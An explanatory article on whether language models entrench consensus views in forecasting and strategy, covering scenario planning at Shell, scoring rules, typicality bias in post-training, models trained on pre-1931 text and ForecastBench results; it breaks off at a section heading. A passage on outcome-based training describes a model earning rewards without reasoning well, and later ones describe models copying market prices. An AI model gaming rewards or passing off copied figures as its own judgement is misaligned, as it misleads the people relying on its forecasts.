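# Do language models entrench consensus views in forecasting and strategy work?

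## The official future and what it would mean to entrench it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies, public bodies and investors now use them for work that once went to analysts and consultants. They ask for forecasts (how likely is a recession next year?) and advice on strategy (should we still build the second factory?).

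The text that a language model learns from mostly records what people already think. A common worry is therefore that a model will return the future that everybody expects, together with whatever strategy is in fashion, and that organizations will find their own assumptions harder to question. Scenario planners call those assumptions the *official future*, meaning the future that an organization's plans take for granted, often without anyone having stated it. *Entrenchment* means that more people hold a consensus view, or people hold it more firmly, because of the use of a model rather than new evidence.

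### Where the idea comes from

In scenario planning, managers write a few contrasting stories about the world their organization may face and test their plans against each one. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace the method to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military in the 1950s, and credit the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell with bringing it into business in the 1970s.

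Pierre Wack, an economist who directed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, described how that happened in *Scenarios* (1985). In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead, which its designers had unconsciously built for a world of "more of the same". Managers shared what Wack called an implicit worldview, which he summed up as drilling for oil, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding markets.

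By September 1972 his team had concluded that the oil-producing countries would soon have good reasons to hold back output, and that prices would rise steeply. The team gave top management two families of scenarios. One described the disruption and possible responses to it, while the other assumed there would be enough oil and spelled out what that would require. One scenario in the second family needed three "miracles": large new reserves in every oil province at once, producing countries willing to run down those reserves for money that inflation would erode, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Spelling out these conditions made the managers' own expectations look much less safe.

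Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on the warning in the following months. The oil embargo of October 1973 convinced the rest. Wack concluded that he should have aimed to change how managers saw reality, because a well-argued document achieved little otherwise. He was writing about his own department, so he may have given it too much credit. A later account in Harvard Business Review (2013) agrees with him that prediction was never really the purpose of Shell's scenarios.

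Peter Schwartz, who like Wack worked in planning at Shell, used the term "official future" in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), though Wack himself did not use it. According to The Systems Thinker's review of the book, *Planning for Multiple Futures*, Schwartz means the future that an organization considers most likely, or the one it most desires. He objects that organizations plan only for that future, without testing decisions against other outcomes or watching for signs of them. The official future is often unstated, so finding it takes some work. Monitor Institute's *What If?*, a guide for nonprofits, recommends interviewing decision-makers about what they consider certain, working out what the existing strategy implies, and then asking insiders and outsiders to challenge the draft that results.

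IBM's entry into personal computers is a case where such an assumption failed. In *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, Schwartz says that nine IBM men forecast in 1980 that 241,683 personal computers would sell over five years, with sales peaking in 1983. They thought that nobody would want a second one and that customers would go back to large mainframes. Actual sales were 25 million, about a hundred times the forecast. Because the market looked too small to justify developing its own parts, IBM took the chip from Intel and the operating system from Bill Gates. Schwartz believes that this decision almost killed the company. He is a consultant interpreting the story with hindsight, and it favours his own method, but the size of the forecasting error doesn't depend on his interpretation.

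Schwartz's method does not prevent this either. He admits that two weeks before the Mexican peso collapsed, his consultancy's three scenarios for Mexico were good, better and best. He blames a room full of people who were all talking to themselves.

An official future can also survive a direct challenge. Chermack and colleagues summarize a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team from outside the leadership wrote scenarios that included commercial spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the center's leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote replacements that kept the traditional assumptions. Many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The rejected ideas still influenced the center later, partly through partnerships with industry.

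None of the organizations in these cases simply adopted a view from outside. An official future is internal, and may be more optimistic or pessimistic than what most outside experts expect. A language model that only repeated the experts' views could therefore still lead an organization to question its official future, if its assumptions differed from theirs.

### How a model gives a probability, and how to score it

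Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of text), and the training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In the second, called post-training, developers use human preferences or checked outcomes to shape the model's answers. To get a forecast, a user writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, often adds recent news, and asks for a probability. The model produces some reasoning and then a figure such as "15%". That figure is generated text, and another run may produce 20%, so researchers often take the median of several runs. They can also skip the written answer and read off the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next word, which may differ from the written figure.

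A *consensus forecast* is the combined view of a group, such as a median of forecasters, a survey average or a market price. A *base rate* is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. For example, *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) reports 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of about 12%.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time.

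Suppose that one of ten countries goes into recession. A forecaster who gave every country a 10% chance has nine squared errors of 0.01 and one of 0.81, which average to a Brier score of 0.09. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions but hasn't identified which country is most at risk. A forecaster who gave 60% to the country that went into recession and 5% to each of the others scores about 0.018. One who ruled out recession everywhere scores 0.10, hardly worse than giving every country the base rate. A forecaster can therefore get a respectable average score while dismissing the only event that mattered.

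### Four claims that are easy to run together

The charge that models entrench the consensus contains at least four separate claims:

- **Agreement:** the model gives the same answer as the consensus.
- **Over-reliance:** the model leans on the consensus more than the evidence warrants.
- **Sameness:** different models give the same answer.
- **Entrenchment:** using models makes people hold the consensus more widely or more firmly.

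An invented case shows how they differ. A port plans to build a new terminal because it expects container traffic to grow. Outside analysts also expect growth, and their median forecast gives a 10% chance that traffic will be lower in five years than it is today. The port's director asks a language model for the same probability, and a colleague asks two other models. The consensus stays at 10% in every row below.

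| The only true claim | What the evidence supports | The director's model | The two other models | The board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 10% | 10% | 4% and 25% | Thinks as before |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 25% | 55% and 70% | Less sure of growth |
| Sameness | 50% | 50% | 50% and 50% | Less sure of growth |
| Entrenchment | 50% | 50% | 65% and 80% | Surer of growth |

In the agreement row, the analysts are right, and the model matches them because it has weighed the same evidence well. The other three rows assume that the port's largest customer has just signed with a rival and that the analysts have not yet accounted for it. A model that answers 25% has moved away from the consensus but still given it too much weight. The board takes even that figure as a warning, so the model's mistaken answer has made the official future less entrenched. When all three models answer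 50%, their answers are uniform and correct.

The entrenchment row is perhaps the least obvious. In this case, the model would give a sound forecast to anyone who asked, but the board never sees that forecast. The director has used the model to draft the case for the terminal, and the draft is good enough to persuade several doubters.

These claims call for different evidence. Comparing a model's answers with the consensus is enough to test agreement. Over-reliance is harder to test because nobody can look up what the evidence supports on a real question, so researchers have to collect outcomes across many questions and check whether the model would have scored better by moving further from the crowd. Sameness does harm mainly when models share mistakes, so researchers need to measure whether their errors are correlated. Testing entrenchment requires studying people, ideally by comparing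 those who used a model with similar people who did not.

The effects these claims describe can still reinforce one another. If several models rely too heavily on the same published consensus, they will also give similar answers, and a manager who checks one model against another may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### When it pays to agree with the crowd

Agreement on its own is a poor ground for complaint, because a consensus forecast usually beats most of the people who contribute to it. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 1%, 3% and 5%, and growth turns out to be 2%. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, an average of about 3.7. Their average forecast is 3%, with a squared error of only 1. The gap of about 2.7 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, and this holds for any set of numbers:

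squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

So the average forecast is never worse than the individual forecasts are on average, and it improves on them most when they disagree. If all three economists had said 3%, averaging would not have helped. Averaging also cannot remove an error that every forecaster shares.

Wack worried about shared mistakes. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually about right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which it mostly does, so people come to depend on them. They then miss the large shifts that make whole strategies obsolete. He noted that in the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It fell by 1.8%. He also reprinted a summary of what business executives had expected of the 1970s. They expected inflation of nearly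 4½% a year, slightly above economists' projections, and only mild recessions in an economy that had apparently become more "recession-proof". Executives and economists broadly agreed about inflation, and neither group anticipated the oil shock.

The loss from such a miss depends on what the organization has committed based on the forecast. A firm that can change its prices next month loses little, but a refinery or a tanker fleet takes years to build and longer to pay off. Shell's planners worried most about such commitments.

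Abandoning the consensus too early also has drawbacks. Wack's team estimated how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that came five or fifteen years later than expected. A model that predicted upheaval every year would be useless to a planner, even though its forecasts differed from the consensus.

### Economists miss turning points too

Language models' failures to predict a break from trend should be judged against how well people predict one. An and colleagues examined forecasts of annual economic growth for 63 countries, 29 advanced and 34 emerging, from 1992 to 2014. They compared the forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) issues each April and October with private-sector averages from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys forecasters. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession. The private-sector consensus performed as follows.

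| Date of the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

All five early successes came in the later part of the sample, from the Great Recession on. In the earlier part, the consensus in April of the preceding year missed all 70 recessions. Over the whole sample, that April consensus was right in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases, while a forecaster who never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153.

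The IMF did no better, forecasting six recessions at the same early date. Its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the private sector, so a planner who consulted both got little more than one opinion. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a worse result from the economist Andrew Brigden, whose count included economies as small as Nauru. He found that by the spring of a given year, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of that year's downturns.

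These numbers show that headline forecasts give almost no early warning of recession, but not that forecasters thought recession impossible. A forecast of 2% growth is a central estimate, and the person who makes it may still think there is a one-in-five chance of recession. When recessions happen in only 12% of years, even a very good central estimate will seldom fall below zero a year ahead. Picking out the recession years afterwards also guarantees that the forecasts for them look too high. To judge how well forecasters anticipate rare events, we have to test the probabilities they state.

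Another of the study's results avoids this problem because it covers good years as well as bad. If forecasters took in news fully as it arrived, one revision would not help predict the next. An and colleagues found that when the consensus forecast for a country fell by one point between October and April, it tended to fall by about another third of a point by the following October. For IMF forecasts, the further fall was about a fifth of a point. Forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough, as they would if they relied too much on an existing view. In recession years the effect was smaller and could not be distinguished from zero.

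An and colleagues consider three explanations for why forecasters miss recessions, but do not settle on one. Forecasters may lack the information, because data arrive late, models are weak or the triggering shock is unpredictable. They may lack the incentive, if wrongly predicting a recession would hurt their reputation more than correctly predicting one would help it. Or they may be slow to revise their beliefs. The consensus missed booms as well, and in December of a boom year it was still about 1.5 points too low. The researchers take this as some support for the information explanation, since fear of raising a false alarm would not obviously stop anyone from predicting good news.

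Whether language models would miss recessions too depends partly on why economists miss them. If the necessary data don't exist yet, a model will probably miss recessions much as economists do. If economists miss them because they are protecting their careers, a model might do better because it doesn't have that incentive. But much of what it learned about the economy came from people who had careers to protect, which could reduce this advantage.

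## Why training on text might favour the expected answer

Economists' forecasts, and the caution behind them, are part of what a language model learns from. The worry that models lean towards the consensus rests on an argument about that learning:

1. Common views take up more of the training text than rare ones.
2. A model that learns to predict text gives common continuations more probability.
3. Post-training narrows the model's answers further, towards what sounds familiar.
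4. The answer a user gets by default is therefore the common one.

All four steps are partly right, but the argument is a good deal stronger for open-ended advice than for forecasts.

### From common text to common answers

The first step is less certain than it sounds, because how often people write something down is a poor guide to how many of them believe it. Newspapers report plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings. People also write little about what they all take for granted, so an organization's official future may rarely be stated in print. It can still shape the text indirectly, for instance if every business plan in an industry projects rising sales.

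For the second step, *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the journal Strategy Science about what language models can do for strategists, offers a simple example. Suppose 90% of the training text names Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet* and 10% names Christopher Marlowe. The training procedure penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a share q of the texts say "Shakespeare" and the model gives that word a probability p, the average penalty is

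−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. The model does best by giving Shakespeare 90% and Marlowe 10%. Prediction alone reproduces the majority's share without exaggerating it.

The exaggeration comes when software turns these probabilities into an answer. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, Marlowe appears about once in ten runs. But many systems discard the unlikely words first. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a set total. If that total is 90%, Shakespeare reaches it alone, so Marlowe never appears.

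These shares also depend on the prompt. In the port example, a prompt that mentions the lost customer resembles different texts from one that doesn't, and a model that writes out its reasoning adds that reasoning to its context before it gives a number. So a "common" answer is one that is common in text resembling the context, and it may be rare in text overall.

*Mean Articulation Machines* also relies on experiments that McCoy and colleagues reported in 2023. Models could decode a cipher that appears often in text, which shifts each letter by 13 places, but failed at the same task with shifts of 2 or 8 places. They recalled famous people's birthdays 99% of the time and obscure people's about 23% of the time. These results are old, and they concern skill and memory. A model can know more about Jeff Bezos than about a minor executive without preferring majority opinions to minority ones.

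TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is more relevant. Models often repeat these misconceptions, for example that ostriches bury their heads when scared. According to the same paper, post-training makes this less frequent but does not end it. Here post-training moves answers away from what people commonly write, which is the opposite of step 3.

### A likely sentence and a likely event

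A language model assigns probabilities to words, and the probability of a sentence is different from the probability that the event it describes will happen. A recession, for example, can be described as "output fell", "the economy shrank" or "GDP contracted". A model that gave each wording a 4% chance would be giving recession a 12% chance in total, even though each sentence looked very unlikely on its own. A near-certain event can also be improbable as text because people rarely mention it, as with the sun rising tomorrow.

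A sentence can also state a probability. After a question about next year's recession risk, the most likely continuation might be "about 12%". The model may give that continuation a probability of 70%, but the 70% is not an estimate about the economy. So a model that always produced its most likely sentence could still give unlikely events the right odds, if it had learned from texts that did so.

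The probability a model gives to the single word "Yes" is harder to interpret. Suppose a model learned from economists who each thought there was a one-in-five chance of recession and who all wrote "No" when asked whether one was coming. A perfect text predictor would give "Yes" almost no probability, which would correctly predict the economists' answers but understate the risk of recession. If it had learned from a quiz about past years with the answers printed underneath, it would give "Yes" about 12%, the base rate. The same training procedure can produce either figure, depending on which texts the prompt resembles. The first case is one way that a consensus of central estimates, like the one An and colleagues studied, could turn into overconfidence.

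### How human ratings reward the familiar

Step 3 has the best worked-out mechanism. In a common form of post-training, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the raters have a *typicality bias*, meaning that they prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to process. The researchers write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

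r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well the answer does the task, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave this answer before post-training, and ε is noise. If the weight α is above zero, then the more typical of two equally good answers earns the higher reward.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The paper measured typicality with two different base models (models that have not yet gone through post-training), which gave α estimates of 0.57 and 0.65, each ±0.07. Some of this effect may not be bias, because typical text is probably also clearer on average, and clarity is a fair reason to call an answer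 helpful.

Developers usually also penalize the model for drifting away from the base model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The exponent γ does the narrowing. Suppose a base model gives three equally good strategy suggestions 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 3, these become 78%, 17% and 5%. With γ = 6, the first gets 95% and the last less than half a percent. A slight preference among raters can thus become a very strong one in the model if β is small. (The estimate of 0.57 can't simply go into this formula. The researchers computed it from the average log-probability per word fragment, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

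The narrowing is strongest among answers of equal quality. If raters can tell that an unusual answer is better, its r_true is higher, and with a small β that advantage can outweigh its unfamiliarity. Raters can't check whether a retailer should expand into Brazil the way they can check a sum, so they are more likely to favour the familiar suggestion.

Variety does fall in practice. *Verbalized Sampling* follows a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), built on Meta's Llama 3.1, through its post-training. The paper measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, with 0% for no difference. The score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after training on human preferences. Studies disagree about which stage is responsible. In this test, variety already dropped in the earlier stage, where the model learns to imitate example answers. *Character-Name Concentration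 in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that instead found that imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Liu also found that after post-training, between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all meant the same thing. For a factual question, that may be what the user wants. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats too much variety as a problem alongside too little, so not all models err in the same direction.

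None of these figures is about forecasts. To find out whether post-training also distorts the probabilities models assign to rare events, researchers have to compare those probabilities before and after post-training.

### How much variety a prompt can restore

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is to change the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The researchers reason that the most likely single joke is a stereotype, whereas the most likely list with probabilities should resemble the whole range that the base model learned. On the Llama-based model, this kept the variety score at about 15% after preference training, which is nearly three times the score for an ordinary request and 66.8% of the base model's variety. Across commercial and open models, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and the larger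 models gained more.

The average scores for creative writing also show how much of this comes simply from asking for several answers at once.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Asking for a plain list produces more than half of the improvement on all three tasks, and nearly all of it for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that also asking for probabilities gave no reliable improvement. On a set of simple questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 94% of the answers when the prompt asked for all of them and 92% when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did about one percentage point better with the probabilities.

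Planners who borrow the technique should be careful with its numbers, because they are probabilities of answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states, the stated probabilities came fairly close to a stand-in for what models learn in pretraining, the first stage of training. That is a success for the method, but a manager who asks for five scenarios and gets "new competitor: 0.12" may be seeing how typical the suggestion is rather than how likely the competitor is to appear. None of the paper's tasks involved forecasting a real event.

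### Galileo, the Wright brothers and the iPhone

Some strategy scholars see a more basic problem than lost variety. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published until then. It is asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the sun. Aristotle, Ptolemy's careful calculations and the popular textbooks all put the Earth at the center, and the few texts that disagree have little influence on the model. Felin and Holweg expect it to call Galileo deluded. They think it would more readily endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular among educated people.

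Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly because no bird above 50 pounds can. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought it impossible. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in an attempt in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's attempts failed publicly, and the New York Times guessed that success would take between one and ten million years. Wilbur Wright had written in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible", and he and his brother flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

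Felin and Holweg call this a *data-belief asymmetry*, meaning that the brothers' belief went beyond the existing data. That belief led them to break flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering and to experiment on each, which produced the evidence that everyone else lacked. Felin and Holweg argue that a system that matches its beliefs to existing data has no reason to start such experiments.

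In Felin and Holweg's view, no rational person who updated on the evidence should have believed in flight, so their objection applies to superforecasters as much as to language models. They also concede that they chose the example opportunistically, that it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea is a delusion or ahead of its time, and that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they attribute only to people. The second concession is the most important because for centuries inventors had been building machines that didn't fly, and a forecaster who gave each machine a good chance of flying would have had a terrible Brier score.

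Expecting a project to succeed is also different from deciding to back it. A 2% chance is worth taking if the payoff is a hundred times the stake. A model's forecast that the Wright brothers had a 2% chance of success would have hindered them only if somebody had read 2% as "no".

*Mean Articulation Machines* reaches a similar conclusion from the frequency argument. It ranks tasks by how much they depend on well-documented patterns. Summaries and standard strategy frameworks are easy for models, analogies are somewhat harder, and a strategy that contradicts its industry's beliefs is close to the hardest. The paper's main example is Apple's 2007 iPhone, which it argues a language model could not have envisioned. The phone went against accepted wisdom on at least five points: it had no physical keyboard, had no removable battery, ran something close to a desktop operating system, used glass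 where rivals used plastic, and launched without support for the fastest mobile network.

Nobody tested this, and the paper acknowledges that no benchmark measures truly new strategic ideas. A model asked for ten phone designs that break the industry's rules could easily suggest one without a keyboard. The difficult part is recognizing which of the ten will sell, and that was difficult for people too, including Microsoft's chief executive, who laughed at the iPhone.

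The written record is also less uniform than these examples suggest. Lilienthal left notebooks and data, which the Wrights studied, and Langley was a scientist who took flight seriously enough to attempt it in public. People enjoy writing about failed predictions, so a current model's training text includes Kelvin's mistake and IBM's forecast for personal computers. A model could learn from these cases that confident experts are sometimes badly wrong. It is less clear whether that would affect its answer to a live question, where the text doesn't yet show which experts are mistaken.

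### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Researchers can now build something close to Felin and Holweg's imagined model by training only on text from before a given date. An ordinary model won't work because it has learned how history turned out, a problem known as lookahead bias. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a collection of Polish text from before 1918, lists several projects that train models this way. One is ChronoGPT, a series built for forecasting without hindsight, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

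Two projects used models trained on much older text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913. They then measured how improbable the model rated the wording in descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025. It rated descriptions of events after 1913 as more improbable, while a modern Llama model showed no such jump. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did much the same with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Improbability rose after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

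We can't tell from either result whether the models rely too heavily on the views of their time. The 1960s would surprise any forecaster from 1930, however good. The measure is also the probability a model assigns to sentences, which can be low because the events are unexpected or because the names and vocabulary are unfamiliar.

Some of talkie's answers do support the charge. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, they treated a second world war as doubtful and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. That is the "more of the same" that Wack found in Shell's 1965 planning system. But these are anecdotes from a chatbot, without scored probabilities or a comparison with informed people in 1930. The model was also exposed to later knowledge. Levine and colleagues report that it has some details of the Second World War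 and the United Nations, and they used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during post-training.

They also tried it on Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. After seeing a few examples, it wrote some correct programs, but only ones that were a single line long or made small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a function that shifted letters forward by five places, and it changed a plus to a minus to produce the function that shifts them back.

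Another project trained a model on text from before 1900, the right cutoff for the flight example, but its developers tested it on physics instead. According to Hugging Face's page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, they rewarded the model for working out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain observations such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on their physics test. However, the developers supplied the observations and already knew which theory had to be replaced. The project's standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

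A proper test would ask such a model a few hundred questions that were open at the time, including how likely it was that a machine would carry a person through the air by 1910, and compare its scores with those of the period's experts.

### Training on what happened

Developers can also train models on outcomes. They give the model a question and the information available before the event, have it produce a probability, and reward it according to how well that probability matched what happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing this on a large scale, and cites work by Turtel and colleagues in which such training improved forecasts.

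Suppose the penalty is the Brier score. If an event's real chance is q and the model states f, the expected penalty is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

which is smallest when f = q. The consensus does not appear in the formula. In the port example, a model that copied the analysts' 10% when the evidence supported 50% would expect a penalty of 0.41, against 0.25 for answering 50%. Over many questions, this kind of training should therefore push a model away from the crowd wherever the crowd is predictably wrong.

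Lee and colleagues describe three difficulties. First, outcomes are noisy and similar events can be scarce. When something with a 20% chance happens, a model that correctly predicted 20% gets a penalty of 0.64, while a model that predicted 60% gets only 0.16. Thousands of similar questions would average this out, but events such as oil embargoes are too rare for that. Second, most of history is hard to use because the model has already learned how it turned out. Third, a model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without learning to reason well. For example, it might learn that most dramatic events people ask about never happen, which would improve its average score but make it more likely to dismiss a turning point.

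The training target also matters. Lee and colleagues want to draw many more questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. If developers rewarded a model for matching the market's price instead of the outcome, they would be training it to repeat the consensus.

### Mathematics has a proof checker

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Mathematicians had spent decades bringing the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. Many correctly expected a faster method, but thought the exponent would fall to 2, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result has overtaken the view in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models cannot make scientific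 breakthroughs because of how they work, and that much of their success in mathematics comes from recombining familiar patterns.

OpenAI also released a disproof by an AI of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

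These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can only return what its training text already favours. In the matrix case, the AI could have repeated the popular guess, but the proof ruled that guess out.

It is much less clear how far this applies to strategy. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of what anyone expected, and a program such as Lean can check it line by line, as it did for the Hirsch result. With a checker, a system can try a great many strange ideas without anyone first having to find them plausible, then discard the failures, and developers can reward a model for the ideas that pass.

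A strategy has no such checker. It produces one result, years later, which also depends on luck and how rivals respond. Flight was closer to mathematics in this respect, since the Wrights could build something, see whether it flew and try again. Companies can do this with parts of a strategy, for instance by selling a prototype in one city or asking for forecasts that resolve within months. But a port cannot build its terminal twenty times and keep the most profitable version, so someone, such as a director, or another language model has to choose among the proposals beforehand. Either may have the same preference for the familiar that Zhang and colleagues found in human raters.

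## Whether models add information to the market price

Researchers can check a forecast against what happened, but they can seldom do this with a strategy. If people were also betting on the event, researchers can check whether a model's forecast improved on the market price. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and trades at 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. A model that only repeats this figure will look accurate, because market prices usually are, but anyone who has looked up the price will learn nothing from the model.

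### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

Most of the evidence comes from a test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ForecastBench* and that the Forecasting Research Institute still runs. Every two weeks, the institute publishes 500 questions that nobody can answer yet. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, counts of riots and Wikipedia pages. One from September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. These come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these sites pool forecasts without betting, so "price" here also includes crowd forecasts.

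In the main tournament, teams can use any tools, including web search. The institute also gives them the market price for each market question, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute records this price when it compiles the questions, ten days before forecasts are due.

Some entrants get harder questions than others, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the squared error of the forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date, so a lower score is better. Suppose the price is 0.70, a forecaster says 0.60, and the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's squared error is 0.36 and the price's is 0.49, so the adjusted score is −0.13. If the event had happened, the errors would have been 0.16 and 0.09, and the adjusted score would have been 0.07. A forecaster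 who copies the price scores zero either way.

Being right to disagree with the market improves the score only slightly on average. If the real chance is 60%, this forecaster gains an average of 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01 per question. If the market was right at 70%, the forecaster loses an average of 0.01. Luck changes the score on any one question by far more than that.

The leaderboard converts the results to a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) proposed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the Brier Index:

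Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. For market questions, the institute first adds the market's average squared error back to the adjusted score to make it comparable to an ordinary Brier score.

### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

The human benchmark comes from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) answered questions from one round. Their median forecast beat every model at the time, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.122 for the best model, which had access to the market prices.

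Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed a tie in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It tested whether the leading systems' scores differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. The p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. P-values this high mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is equal. On market questions alone, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

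The institute cautioned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which becomes less reliable with time, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It also said the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results suggest a tie rather than an AI lead. The superforecasters and the current systems have not answered any of the same questions.

Good Judgment replied sharply in *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main objection is that the institute compared systems that keep improving with two-year-old data on human forecasters. This objection is fair, and the institute concedes much of it.

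Good Judgment also overstates its case when it complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. According to Karger and colleagues, about halfway through the nine-day exercise the superforecasters moved to a group stage, where they could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. But the groups were small. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment says that even its most basic jobs use at least 16 forecasters per question, twice the average in the 2024 round, and that they update their forecasts as news arrives.

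A third complaint concerns the questions. The institute values market questions because they often require judgment about one-off events, but Good Judgment points out that they also include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which is close to a database question. Good Judgment adds that professionals have led AI by a large margin in the tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. That evidence is now out of date. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead that season was tiny and not statistically significant.

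The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On November 19, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters.

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that the top systems may not be forecasting independently, but only reworking market prices. This objection matters most here because it applies however well the models score.

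### Models that copy the price

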